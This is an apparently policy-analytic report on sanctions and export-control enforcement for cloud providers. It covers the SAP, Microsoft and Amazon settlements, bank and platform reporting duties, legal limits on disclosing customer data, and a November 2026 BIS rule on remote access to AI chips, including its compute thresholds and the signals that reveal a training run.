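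Some Microsoft employees deliberately got around the company's controls. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian oil and gas company, employees in Russia arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym. BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes seven transactions that gave two Russian organizations on the Entity List access to software. One builds warships for the Russian Navy. Employees either ordered the licenses in the names of unlisted parties or added them to the contracts of unlisted affiliates.

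Microsoft found the violations while voluntarily reviewing past transactions. It then examined thousands of sales and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the correspondence. It closed the sanctioned customers' accounts, deactivated their license keys, and disciplined or dismissed the employees involved.

It also built a screening system that collects data from a customer's first contact with the company and keeps checking it, rather than only at a sale. This suits a cloud service because a customer may come under sanctions during a subscription. A team whose members speak 16 foreign languages between them investigates possible matches. It has shared its findings with a company that sells screening lists, so other firms benefit too.

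OFAC halved the base penalty of $5,960,532 to $2,980,266. It credited Microsoft for disclosing, cooperating and improving its controls, and noted that it had no evidence that managers or staff in the United States had known about the violations. BIS set a penalty of $624,013 but reduced it by $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement. Microsoft paid about $3.3 million in total.

### Amazon

Amazon's settlement mostly concerned low-value retail orders, not its cloud business, but it shows how badly automated screening can work at a sophisticated company. OFAC (2020) found that between 2011 and 2018 Amazon accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from staff of sanctioned countries' embassies, and from people on OFAC's sanctions list. Its software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea and "Krimea" is a common variant spelling. It also missed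 orders addressed to Iranian embassies and, in several hundred cases, listed people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

Amazon also committed apparent violations by failing to report some transactions on time. When the United States imposed sanctions on Crimea, OFAC gave companies a short time to wind down their business there, on condition that they report the transactions. Amazon reported 245 on time but failed to do so for another 362, which therefore lost their authorization.

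After discovering the problems, Amazon hired more compliance staff, had internal and outside experts review its screening, and began adding automated controls. It created its own screening lists and improved its blocking of IP addresses from sanctioned places, updating the blocks automatically as those addresses changed. In the settlement, it promised further improvements.

Amazon paid $134,523, although the statutory maximum was more than $1 billion. The payment was half the value of the orders and equal to the base penalty. OFAC counted Amazon's clean record, disclosure, cooperation and new controls in its favor. The aggravating factors were Amazon's careless screening, its size and sophistication, and orders of personal security products for people at Iranian embassies in Tokyo and Brussels.

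Disclosure reduced the base penalty. Without it, the 362 unreported transactions alone would have added at least $362,000, at OFAC's minimum of $1,000 each. But even a penalty several times larger would have been trivial for Amazon, so the discount is unlikely to explain why it invested in better screening. It seems more plausible that Amazon wanted to avoid a much harsher penalty for a second failure, or damage to its reputation.

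### How OFAC adjusted the three penalties

OFAC classified all three cases as voluntarily disclosed and non-egregious, so it calculated the base penalties the same way, but the final amounts differed considerably.

| Company | Value of transactions | Base penalty | OFAC settlement | Change from base | Settlement as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | $3,693,898 | $1,316,157 | $2,132,174 | 62% higher | 58% |
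| Microsoft | $12,105,190 | $5,960,532 | $2,980,266 | 50% lower | 25% |
| Amazon | About $269,000 | $134,523 | $134,523 | None | 50% |

OFAC gave both SAP and Microsoft credit for cooperation and extensive remediation, and it found that both had acted recklessly. Judging from these two cases alone, the most likely reason for the difference is what their managers knew. SAP's board had been told about the missing location checks, and some SAP managers knew that the software was going to Iran. Microsoft discovered its own problem, and OFAC had no evidence that Microsoft's leadership had known about it.

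SAP's case partly supports Arlen's warning that monitoring can increase a company's liability, since SAP's own audits gave OFAC strong evidence of recklessness. But skipping the audits would not have protected SAP, because OFAC also criticized its compliance program as inadequate for a company of its size. Microsoft's review of past sales counted in its favor. A company thus seems to benefit from an audit if it acts on the results, and may be worse off if it ignores them.

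The increase in SAP's penalty did not change what it paid, because its payments to the Justice Department and BIS already covered the whole OFAC settlement. When several agencies act together, an adjustment that one of them makes for a company's compliance program may not change the total the company pays.

### Later cases

More recent cases show that a company can have the recommended controls and still miss sanctioned users. TradeStation, the online broker that settled in March 2026, served customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea for almost a year after what OFAC (2026) called "a series of compliance control failures." The company had two layers of location blocking, but its own software had inadvertently made the second one ineffective (Willkie, 2026). It still needed to test whether its tools worked together.

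Exodus, which makes software for storing and exchanging digital currencies, settled with OFAC in December 2025. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* reports that it agreed to pay $3,103,360 over 254 apparent violations involving customer support for users in Iran. Some of that support allegedly helped those users reach digital-currency exchanges through the company's software. DLA Piper (2026) concludes from this and a similar case that companies may benefit from building sanctions controls into customer support as well as the product. Support requests to a cloud provider could reveal facts about a customer that are missing from the sign-up form.

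Extreme Networks, whose disclosure came too late for a declination, sold cloud subscriptions along with its networking equipment. Its American compliance staff reviewed every order involving Russia, including all nine sales to the missile manufacturer. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026), the manufacturer's name was in a contract that Extreme's Russian subsidiary had bought from another business, but the reviewers did not discover that a sanctioned company owned the manufacturer. The subsidiary named a different customer on later orders, and the reviewers missed that seven of the nine listed the manufacturer's email addresses or Moscow office.

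The reviewers twice asked a distributor for the customer's website, and both times it sent the manufacturer's. When they raised concerns about military ties, the distributor said the site was a mistake and supplied another, and they approved the orders. The warning signs had already reached the people responsible for looking for them, so a rule against approving such orders on the distributor's word would have helped more than better software.

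Companies that host other people's products also have to screen their suppliers. Compliance Week reports that Apple paid $466,912 for hosting and selling the apps of a Slovenian software company between 2015 and 2017, while that company was on OFAC's sanctions list.

The best-known recent example in chip rental is an allegation rather than a settlement. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a data-center company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. It described the November 2026 rule as closing a loophole that had allowed such access. The case is therefore a poor guide to how BIS would treat a data center that discloses a violation of the new rule.

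### Applying these cases to cloud providers

All these violations depended on who the customer was or where it was located. SAP was not allowed to serve an Iranian company, whether the company used the software to manage its payroll or to design weapons. None of the companies had to find out what a customer was computing, so their experience is most relevant to rules based on a customer's location, ownership or headquarters. It provides almost no evidence about a limit on the size of a training run.

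SAP, Microsoft and Amazon all made their largest compliance improvements after discovering violations. SAP is a partial exception because it began blocking downloads by location two years before it disclosed anything. But it did so only after repeated warnings, while illegal downloads were already taking place, and it left its cloud businesses without the same protection. The possibility of credit for a good compliance program was evidently not enough to get these companies to build one in time to prevent the violations. Most of the violations happened before OFAC published its 2019 Framework, so it is unclear from these cases whether clearer guidance would have made a difference.

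The pattern may also make early action by companies look rarer than it is. Suppose 100 cloud companies respond to the offer of leniency by building good screening systems, and 90 of them never have a serious violation. A researcher who read only the settlements would see at most the other ten, and would see them improving their controls only after those controls had failed.

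## Reporting on customers: the record of banks and online platforms

Reduced penalties, including BIS's credit for tips about others, offer little to a company that has done nothing wrong. Yet banks and online platforms in the United States file millions of reports about their customers every year because the law requires them to. Banks must also look for suspicious activity, while platforms may choose whether to look.

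### What banks must report

American banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or is part of a plan to hide such money, or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The same threshold and standard apply to a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, with no reasonable explanation.

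A bank can break this rule by failing to notice what it had reason to suspect, so it has to monitor its customers. This standard is lower than the awareness of a "high probability" that counts as knowledge under the export regulations. The bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

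The law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports, including voluntary ones. The statute, which ACAMS Today quotes, also covers contract claims, so a customer cannot sue a bank for breaching a confidentiality clause by reporting. Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018) reports that courts disagree about how far the protection extends, including whether it requires a good-faith suspicion. The provision on voluntarily notifying BIS of export violations contains no such protection, so a cloud provider that reports an innocent customer takes a greater legal risk than a bank.

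A bank that files a suspicious activity report must not tell the customer about it. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026) explained that a warning could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. But a bank may question the customer about a payment, or say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists. It may do this even if a sensible customer could guess that there is one. A similar rule would let a cloud provider ask a customer what it was training, or cut off its access to chips, without disclosing a report.

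### How many reports investigators use

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed slightly more than half of those. Casinos, brokers and money transmitters also file reports.

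Estimates of how many reports are useful vary widely. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that about 4 percent of more than 640,000 reports that banks filed in 2017 led to follow-up from law enforcement. Banks would like lighter duties, so the group had an interest in a low figure. The figure may also miss some useful reports, because an agent can find a report in FinCEN's database and use it without contacting the bank.

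FinCEN's figures make the reports look much more useful. Officials searched its data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, although one report can appear in many searches and a search may find nothing. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less reliable.

According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the main subject already appeared in suspicious activity reports in nearly 80 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations it opened that year began with a filing from a bank or other business, and FinCEN adds that 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report, or about one in ten of all investigations opened. Investigators seem to use the reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect,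 which requires a large archive covering many customers. A report about an AI developer would probably have to start an investigation, since few people besides the cloud provider could see what the developer was doing.

Better figures are scarce because law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which reports helped, so banks have little basis for improving them.

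Banks also file a simpler report on every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. They and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these in fiscal 2025. GAO found that law enforcement accessed only a small percentage of such reports. The threshold dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A fixed limit on the size of a training run could likewise cover more and more ordinary work as computing power gets cheaper. Bank customers can also split a large cash deposit into several smaller ones to try to stay under the threshold, and a developer could similarly split a training run among providers.

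### How heavy fines can make reports useless

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how a government can backfire when it raises the fine for failing to report in order to get more reports. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction, sees an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

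Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. Its monitoring raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 and for 90 of the 900 innocent ones. The other 820 look normal, but 10 of them are laundering. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction and a report costs $100. If the bank fails to report a case of laundering, the government has a 2 percent chance of discovering it.

For a transaction that looks normal, the bank's chance of being fined is 10/820 × 0.02, or about 1 in 4,100. Reporting it is therefore cheaper than staying silent if the fine is above about $410,000. If the fine is below about $16,000, the bank would save money by not monitoring at all. Between these limits, it monitors and reports only the 180 transactions that raised an alarm.

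If investigators have time for 150 reports, they will find about 75 launderers among the 180 reported transactions. If a larger fine leads the bank to report all 1,000 transactions, 150 investigations will find only about 15, the same as if they had been chosen at random. The bank still knows which 180 looked suspicious, but under the model's assumptions the bank cannot convey this in a short report.

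Takáts proposes lowering the fine and charging banks a fee for each report. The fee is justified because a bank that files a weak report makes everyone else's reports harder to use. In the example, if a report cost $1,000 instead of $100, any fine between about $106,000 and $4.1 million would produce the right reports. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. Takáts also suggests promising banks with good reporting records no fines for a certain period.

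The model implies that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a bank is more likely to be fined for a case it missed. In the example, doubling the chance of discovery to 4 percent halves the highest useful fine to about $205,000. Officials who considered prohibited AI training a grave danger would probably be tempted to do the opposite and impose enormous fines on providers that missed it.

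The American evidence fits Takáts's model but is fairly weak. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed many more reports. Federal money-laundering prosecutions, meanwhile, had peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were. But prosecutions can fall for many reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and Takáts also had to assume that the amount of money laundering stayed roughly constant.

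Research on Italian banks found that official pressure had a better result. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

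Cloud providers may be less likely than banks to overwhelm investigators with weak reports. Few customers can rent thousands of advanced chips for months, so a provider could explain any suspicions about them in detail. The risk would be greater if the reporting duty covered every small customer, or if providers used software to file reports automatically.

### Lighter duties for banks in 2025 and 2026

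The Treasury has recently tried to reduce the number of low-value reports. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to report a customer just for making transactions near the $10,000 cash threshold. Banks also don't have to conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued, or document a decision not to file. The guidance didn't change the law, but it corrected banks' practice of treating as a requirement what FinCEN described as a suggestion.

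In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change. Once a bank had properly established its anti-money-laundering program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and only after consulting FinCEN. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The proposal resembles Takáts' promise of a period without fines, and it would give banks with good compliance programs a more definite reward than OFAC or BIS offers. The rule was still not final in September, when American Banker advertised a seminar on preparing for it (*FinCEN's AML overhaul*, 2026).

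On November 17, FinCEN proposed changes to how banks check their customers. These would affect how often banks collect information about a business customer's owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The chairman of the FDIC (2026), which supervises many banks, welcomed the greater flexibility to focus on serious threats.

Extending the reporting duty to another industry can also take years. FinCEN has postponed the duty for investment advisers until January 2028, according to its proposal in the Federal Register.

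### Online platforms and child abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains, they don't have to search for it. Platforms send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes them to law enforcement.

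Some companies search on a huge scale anyway. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts about 21.2 million reports from online companies in 2025. But only slightly more than 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report did so, and five sent more than 75 percent of the total. Companies can find known images of child sexual abuse automatically by comparing files with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of those images. NCMEC offers such a list. Companies aren't legally required to use it, but 78 had chosen to by the end of the year.

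Some of this concentration is natural, since the largest platforms have the most users and many small ones may have had nothing to report. But many companies probably search very little, because a company that doesn't search will rarely find anything it has to report. When searching is voluntary, offenders can also move to services that don't search. A developer planning prohibited training could likewise look for the cloud provider that checks its customers least.

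Platforms that search for images of child abuse have reasons to do so that most cloud providers lack. Almost everyone condemns child abuse, and hosting images of it can ruin a platform's reputation. The users a platform reports are also individuals who bring in little revenue, while a company training a large model may be among a cloud provider's biggest customers. No list of fingerprints can identify a training run that is illegal only because of its size or the developer's ownership.

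A duty to report can have a large effect even without a duty to search. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended platforms' reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement and raised the maximum fines for willful failures to report. According to NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake Up Call*, trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. Trafficking is unlikely to have increased tenfold in a year, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that its counts measure reporting, not how common crimes are. Apparently, companies had been noticing many cases without reporting them, or they began to look harder once reporting was mandatory.

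Many reports are still of little use. In 2025, more than 10 percent of company reports lacked enough information to show where the offense had occurred. Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse material in AI training data, none with information that could help police find an offender or victim. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that Senator Charles Grassley had written to technology companies about inadequate reports. The article noted that eight companies accounted for 17 million reports and that false alarms waste investigators' time. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services and two others in early 2026. GAO found that banks lacked this kind of feedback.

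### Limits on giving customer data to the government

A cloud provider that wants to report a customer first has to consider the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act covers most cloud providers because it applies to companies that offer electronic communications, or computer storage and processing over a network, to the public. A data center that leases its whole cluster to one chosen customer might not be covered, because it does not serve the public.

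The act distinguishes the contents of communications from records about a customer. Contents include emails, uploaded files and probably training data, and the provider generally may not disclose them to anyone. Records include the customer's name, payments and hours of use. The provider may share these with private parties but may not volunteer them to a federal, state or local government agency unless an exception applies. A customer can sue over a knowing or intentional violation and recover at least $1,000 in damages, plus legal fees.

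The main exceptions are narrow:

- The customer consents.
- The disclosure is necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's own rights or property.
- The provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure.
- The provider is reporting child sexual exploitation to NCMEC.
- The provider came across contents inadvertently, and they appear to concern a crime. In that case it may give them to law enforcement.

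The last exception covers contents but not records. If a technician repairing a server happens to see a message about evading the chip rules, the provider may pass it on to law enforcement. But the provider may not volunteer payment records just because its billing department notices that a new trading company is paying for 5,000 chips through an account in Shanghai. It would need another exception, and the one for an immediate danger of death will rarely apply to a training run.

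The simplest solution is probably for a provider to get consent through its contracts, by stating that it may report suspected violations of export law. A customer might dispute whether accepting a clause in the standard terms was real consent. A government agency can also demand the records. It can get basic facts such as the customer's name, address, session times and means of payment with a subpoena, but it first has to know which provider to ask.

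The act can complicate even a provider's disclosure of its own violation, because BIS expects a full account to identify everyone involved. The provider could argue that it was protecting its own rights, but a consent clause or a subpoena would be safer. Congress could remove the problem by adding an exception for suspected prohibited training, as it did for reports to NCMEC. The act's wording also allows a provider to give records to an international body, because such a body is not a federal, state or local agency. That could matter if a treaty limited training and set up an inspectorate.

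### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to search someone's private files. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. But if the government makes the company search, or encourages it strongly enough, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. A search without a warrant could then be unconstitutional, and prosecutors might not be able to use the evidence.

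A search by a private company can count as a government search even if the government only encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railroads to test certain workers for drugs. The Court treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it strongly preferred testing, and wanted access to the results. It still upheld the tests on safety grounds.

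This is a major reason why Congress has not made platforms search for abuse material. The reporting law states that it imposes no duty to monitor users or search their files. Courts have generally treated platforms that scan by choice as private actors, even though they must report what they find. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent. AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the email and three other attachments. The court ruled that opening them was a search. A private clearinghouse for reports about AI training could face the same objection if Congress gave it similar powers and duties.

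The government can require banks to monitor customers because banks mostly examine their own business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no constitutionally protected interest in a bank's records of his account. A cloud provider's records of a customer's payments, chips used and hours of use look similar, so the government could probably require the provider to review them. This is uncertain because in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court required a warrant for a phone company's detailed records of a customer's location. A duty to read a customer's code or training data would be much harder to defend.

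A modest discount for having a compliance program probably wouldn't turn a provider into the government's agent. The risk would increase if officials specified which customer files to inspect, offered a large reward for doing so and asked for the results. The strength of a Fourth Amendment claim would also depend on the customer. The Supreme Court has held that the amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad if the owner has no substantial connection to the United States. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would have a weak claim, while an American developer suspected of exceeding a treaty limit would have a much stronger one. Even if a court excluded the evidence from a criminal trial, the provider could have stopped the training by ending the contract.

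## What cloud providers must and can find out about their customers

Until November 2026, American export law gave a foreign data-center operator little reason to ask who was behind an order for a thousand advanced chips. The operator may now need a license if the customer is headquartered in China and the order is large enough, so it has to find out where the customer is headquartered and how large the order is.

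### Why renting was not exporting

BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of a computation while the chips stayed in place. BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

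In January 2024, BIS proposed to regulate cloud providers directly instead. The rule would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to collect addresses, payment details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. A provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it.

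An executive order of October 2023 set the interim threshold for such a model at more than 10^26 training operations, on a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 989 trillion operations per second each, so the reporting duty would have applied to very few customers.

The proposal also included an unusual reward for compliance. BIS could have exempted a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a satisfactory program for deterring abuse of its services. The provider would have benefited from the exemption every day, not only after a violation.

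President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an older order that remained in force, but BIS appears never to have finalized them. The November 2026 rule does not revive them. American providers therefore have no general duty to verify foreign customers or to report large training runs.

### The guidance of May 2025

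In May 2025, BIS explained how its existing rules could apply to AI training. An exporter might need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips might need a license to start using them for such training. Americans could also break the law by supporting such training, wherever the chips were.

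A provider can find out where a customer has its headquarters, but it will rarely know how a model will be used after training. A chatbot developer might sell its model to an army two years later. Under the guidance, the government therefore had a strong case mainly against providers that had been told about a military purpose or had ignored obvious signs of one.

BIS also listed warning signs that chips might be diverted, such as a buyer who had not bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, or a data center that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering. These signs help a chip seller spot a front company, but they are less useful to an operator whose customer has a real business and never takes delivery of any chips.

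### Who needs a license under the November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, as section 744.24 of the export regulations. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial intelligence", which BIS attributes to an executive order.

Under the rule, a model's purpose no longer matters. A license is necessary when chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The seller must get the license if it has knowledge, in BIS's broad sense, of such customers at the time of the sale. BIS will decide applications case by case.

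The rule applies to data centers that already have their chips because the regulations count a change in an item's use or user as a transfer within a country. If a Japanese operator buys 1,000 H100s for local customers and rents them all to a Shenzhen company a year later, it needs a license because the chips' use has changed, even though they have not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to an owner that took no part in the original export.

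It also applies to American chips built into foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value, so an operator cannot rely on the kind of calculation that misled Bosch.

Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license, with a deadline of February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline and keeps serving those customers will "face future export restrictions", which could cut it off from the next generation of chips.

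The deadline does not settle whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about past deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. An operator that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 may therefore hesitate to describe its past customers in a license application.

### How many chips the threshold allows

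Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Since 12,000,000 / 15,824 is about 758.3, a data center with at least 759 H100s exceeds the threshold.

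| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

Operators usually install these chips in servers of eight, so 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers are enough. A cluster of that size is large for a start-up but small for a leading AI company. The 2023 executive order's threshold was more than 130 times as high.

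But the threshold limits how much a customer can use at one time, not how long it can use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same 16-bit speed as H100s. 758 such chips, just under the threshold, could provide that many hours in about five months. For a run of 10^26 operations, 758 H100s would need more than ten years if they achieved 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical for large runs. The rule therefore makes the largest training runs impractical without a license but still allows a customer to train models that were impressive quite recently.

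Chips in "linked data centers" count together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between its own linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese company with 400 H100s in Japan and 400 in Finland, and the two sites are linked in this way, the chips' total processing performance is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a license.

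It is less clear what happens when a customer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. Each set of 700 is below the threshold. The customer could connect the sites itself, and the operators might never learn about each other.

BIS also explains the rule in two slightly different ways, referring in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country and in another to "companies". An operator could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each if customers count separately, but would exceed the threshold with the second company if they count together. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry comment on both the threshold and how computing power is added up across customers, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

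### Customers behind customers, and the exemption for recommenders

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This requirement is broader than the test for a license. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a software company based in Singapore with a Singaporean parent, that stake alone does not trigger the license requirement. The operator still has to find the stake and confirm that the company's real headquarters are where it claims.

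The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose an operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Thai reseller, which rents most of them to companies in Beijing. To comply, the operator has to know who the reseller's customers are, which Microsoft and SAP failed to do when they sold software through resellers.

Under one exemption, no license is necessary when the chips run "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator can ask a Chinese retailer to promise in its contract that it will run nothing else, but checking this is difficult. Recommenders are also becoming technically more like language models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters and an architecture similar to that of language models. From outside, training such a system could look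 much like training a chatbot.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule regulates exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that never leaves the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The 2024 proposal would at least have required American providers to identify the foreign customers who rented from them. Without it, a provider in Virginia can face fewer questions from BIS about a Chinese customer than a provider in Japan, unless the customer is under sanctions or the provider knows of a military purpose.

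This result is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese AI developers. It is easier to defend if officials care about control, since American authorities can inspect a data center or cut off its customer much more easily in Virginia than abroad. The gap may not last, as Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access itself.

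The rule also does not cover customers from countries outside the listed group, however large their training runs. A British or American developer that exceeded a treaty limit would not need a license under section 744.24.

The rule also does not appear to require anyone to report a suspicious customer. The reporting duty in BIS's summary belongs to a separate part of the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they file certain reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. They are meant to track exempt chips, and companies have an immediate reason to file them because the exemption depends on it. Companies that disclose a violation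 can get credit for it only under BIS's general policies.

### What a provider can observe

Before the rule, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting banks' identity checks to screen cloud customers for AI risks. Providers would check customers above a threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time to cover the most advanced models without burdening everyone else. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot easily recover a chip.

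*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against violations. Its most important claim for enforcement is that providers mostly already have enough non-confidential information to estimate how much computation a job used and whether it was training a model or running one.

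| What the provider records | What it can learn | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, address and owners | Headquarters and ultimate parent | A front company, a nominee owner or a reseller |
| Payments | Who is funding the work | Paying through another company |
| Login addresses | The country of the users | A connection routed through another country |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computation the customer can have done | Splitting the work among providers |
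| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the job looks like training | Changing how the training works |

A provider could answer most of the remaining questions by inspecting the customer's code and data, but providers usually don't, and some have made it hard for themselves to do so. Amazon says its main server system, Nitro, gives its staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. Customers with trade secrets want this protection. A provider that leases out whole machines may see even less of what happens on them, because the customer installs and runs its own software.

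Billing records are better at ruling out a very large training run than at proving one. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, or about 3.1 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, so the customer could not have completed a run of 10^26 operations. But an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for training. That raises the maximum to about 1.5 × 10^26, so the provider cannot rule out the larger run without knowing which number format the customer used.

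For the November rule, the provider needs much less information. It has to know the number of chips, which is on the invoice, and which companies are using them. A front company can hide the real user even if the provider's technical monitoring is perfect.

### Recognizing a training run

Large training runs have a distinctive pattern. Thousands of chips work on the same step, exchange results and start the next step together, and this cycle often repeats for weeks. Chips used to answer users' questions work more independently, and their load rises and falls with demand.

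The pattern can be visible even on a power meter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of Meta's chips could raise or lower their power use at the same moment during training, for example while waiting to save progress. This made the data center's consumption change by tens of megawatts. Meta described this as an engineering problem in its own training run, not as a way to detect anyone else's. A customer that wanted to hide its training could keep the chips busy with useless calculations during the pauses, but this would use more electricity.

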